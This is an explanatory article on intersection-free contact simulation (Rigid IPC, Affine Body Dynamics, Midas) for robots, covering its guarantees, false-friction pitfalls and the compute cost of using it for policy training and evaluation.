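Rigid IPC, which Ferguson and colleagues presented in *Intersection-free Rigid Body Dynamics*, describes each body by its six degrees of freedom. Points on a rotating body follow curves, and checking curved paths continuously for collisions takes much longer than checking straight ones. Rigid IPC therefore replaces each curve with a series of straight segments and checks each segment with a safety distance. Ferguson and colleagues showed that it could handle chains, bolts and stacks that other simulators failed on, without adjusting settings for each scene, but they acknowledged that it was less efficient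 than the alternatives.

*Affine Body Dynamics* avoids curved paths by using 12 unknowns per body. Three give its position, and the other nine form a matrix that can rotate, stretch and shear it. A very stiff elastic energy keeps the stretching and shearing tiny. Each point's position depends linearly on the 12 numbers, so when they change at a constant rate, the point moves in a straight line and the fast straight-line check applies. A further extension in 2022 added joints, including hinges and sliders, which made a robot simulator like Midas possible.

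For a robot, 12 unknowns per body is still a lot. MuJoCo describes a humanoid by its joint angles, so a 29-joint Unitree G1 needs 35 numbers, 29 for its joints and 6 for its position and orientation. Modeled as 30 affine bodies, the same robot needs 360. Solvers can take advantage of each link connecting to only a few others, so the computation grows more slowly than the number of unknowns suggests, but the gap helps explain why IPC is rare in large training runs.

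### What the guarantee covers

IPC guarantees that the surfaces in the model never intersect, provided that the simulation starts without an intersection and the continuous check never misses a collision. The 650 LIBERO starting states with objects inside the floor or table violate the first condition and would have to be repaired before IPC could run them. If the check misses even one collision, an intersection-free solver can get stuck.

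The guarantee covers only the modeled shapes and the pairs that the engine tests, so a robot can still reach through a cabinet panel that was never modeled, and its legs can pass through each other if that pair is filtered out.

A motion without intersections can still be wrong. If points move in straight lines during each step, the turning rod from the earlier example can still pass a peg that only its tip would hit. Halving the step reduces the 7 mm error to about a quarter of its size.

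The distance $\hat d$ can also add false friction if it is too large. If a peg has 0.5 mm of clearance on each side and $\hat d$ is 1 mm, both walls of the hole push on the peg even when it is perfectly centered. The pushes cancel, but each one produces friction that would not act on a real peg. Setting $\hat d$ well below the clearance avoids this. Chen and colleagues report that Midas can simulate gaps as small as $10^{-7}$ m, far smaller than everyday robots need.

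### Intersection-free simulation in policy training

Besides the cylinder task on which they trained policies, Chen and colleagues simulated a gripper inserting a USB stick into its port. Bullet could not complete the insertion even with a fine convex decomposition, but Midas could. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that using IPC to simulate a gripper brought its grasps much closer to real ones.

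The training runs in Midas lasted only 20 to 30 rounds, and Chen and colleagues call the setup a proof of concept. The setup shows that a policy can learn in an intersection-free simulator, but not that the approach scales to billions of steps. If one IPC step took 0.1 seconds, a billion steps would take about three years on a single processor. Training the walking task in MuJoCo Playground takes 40 minutes on one graphics card.

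Testing a finished policy takes much less time than training one. At the same 0.1 seconds per step, 200 episodes of 500 steps would take under three hours. An engineer could train an assembly policy in a fast simulator, then run it in an intersection-free one and see whether its success rate drops. A drop would not prove that the policy relied on overlap, since friction and motor behavior may also differ, but the failed episodes would be the first ones to examine.
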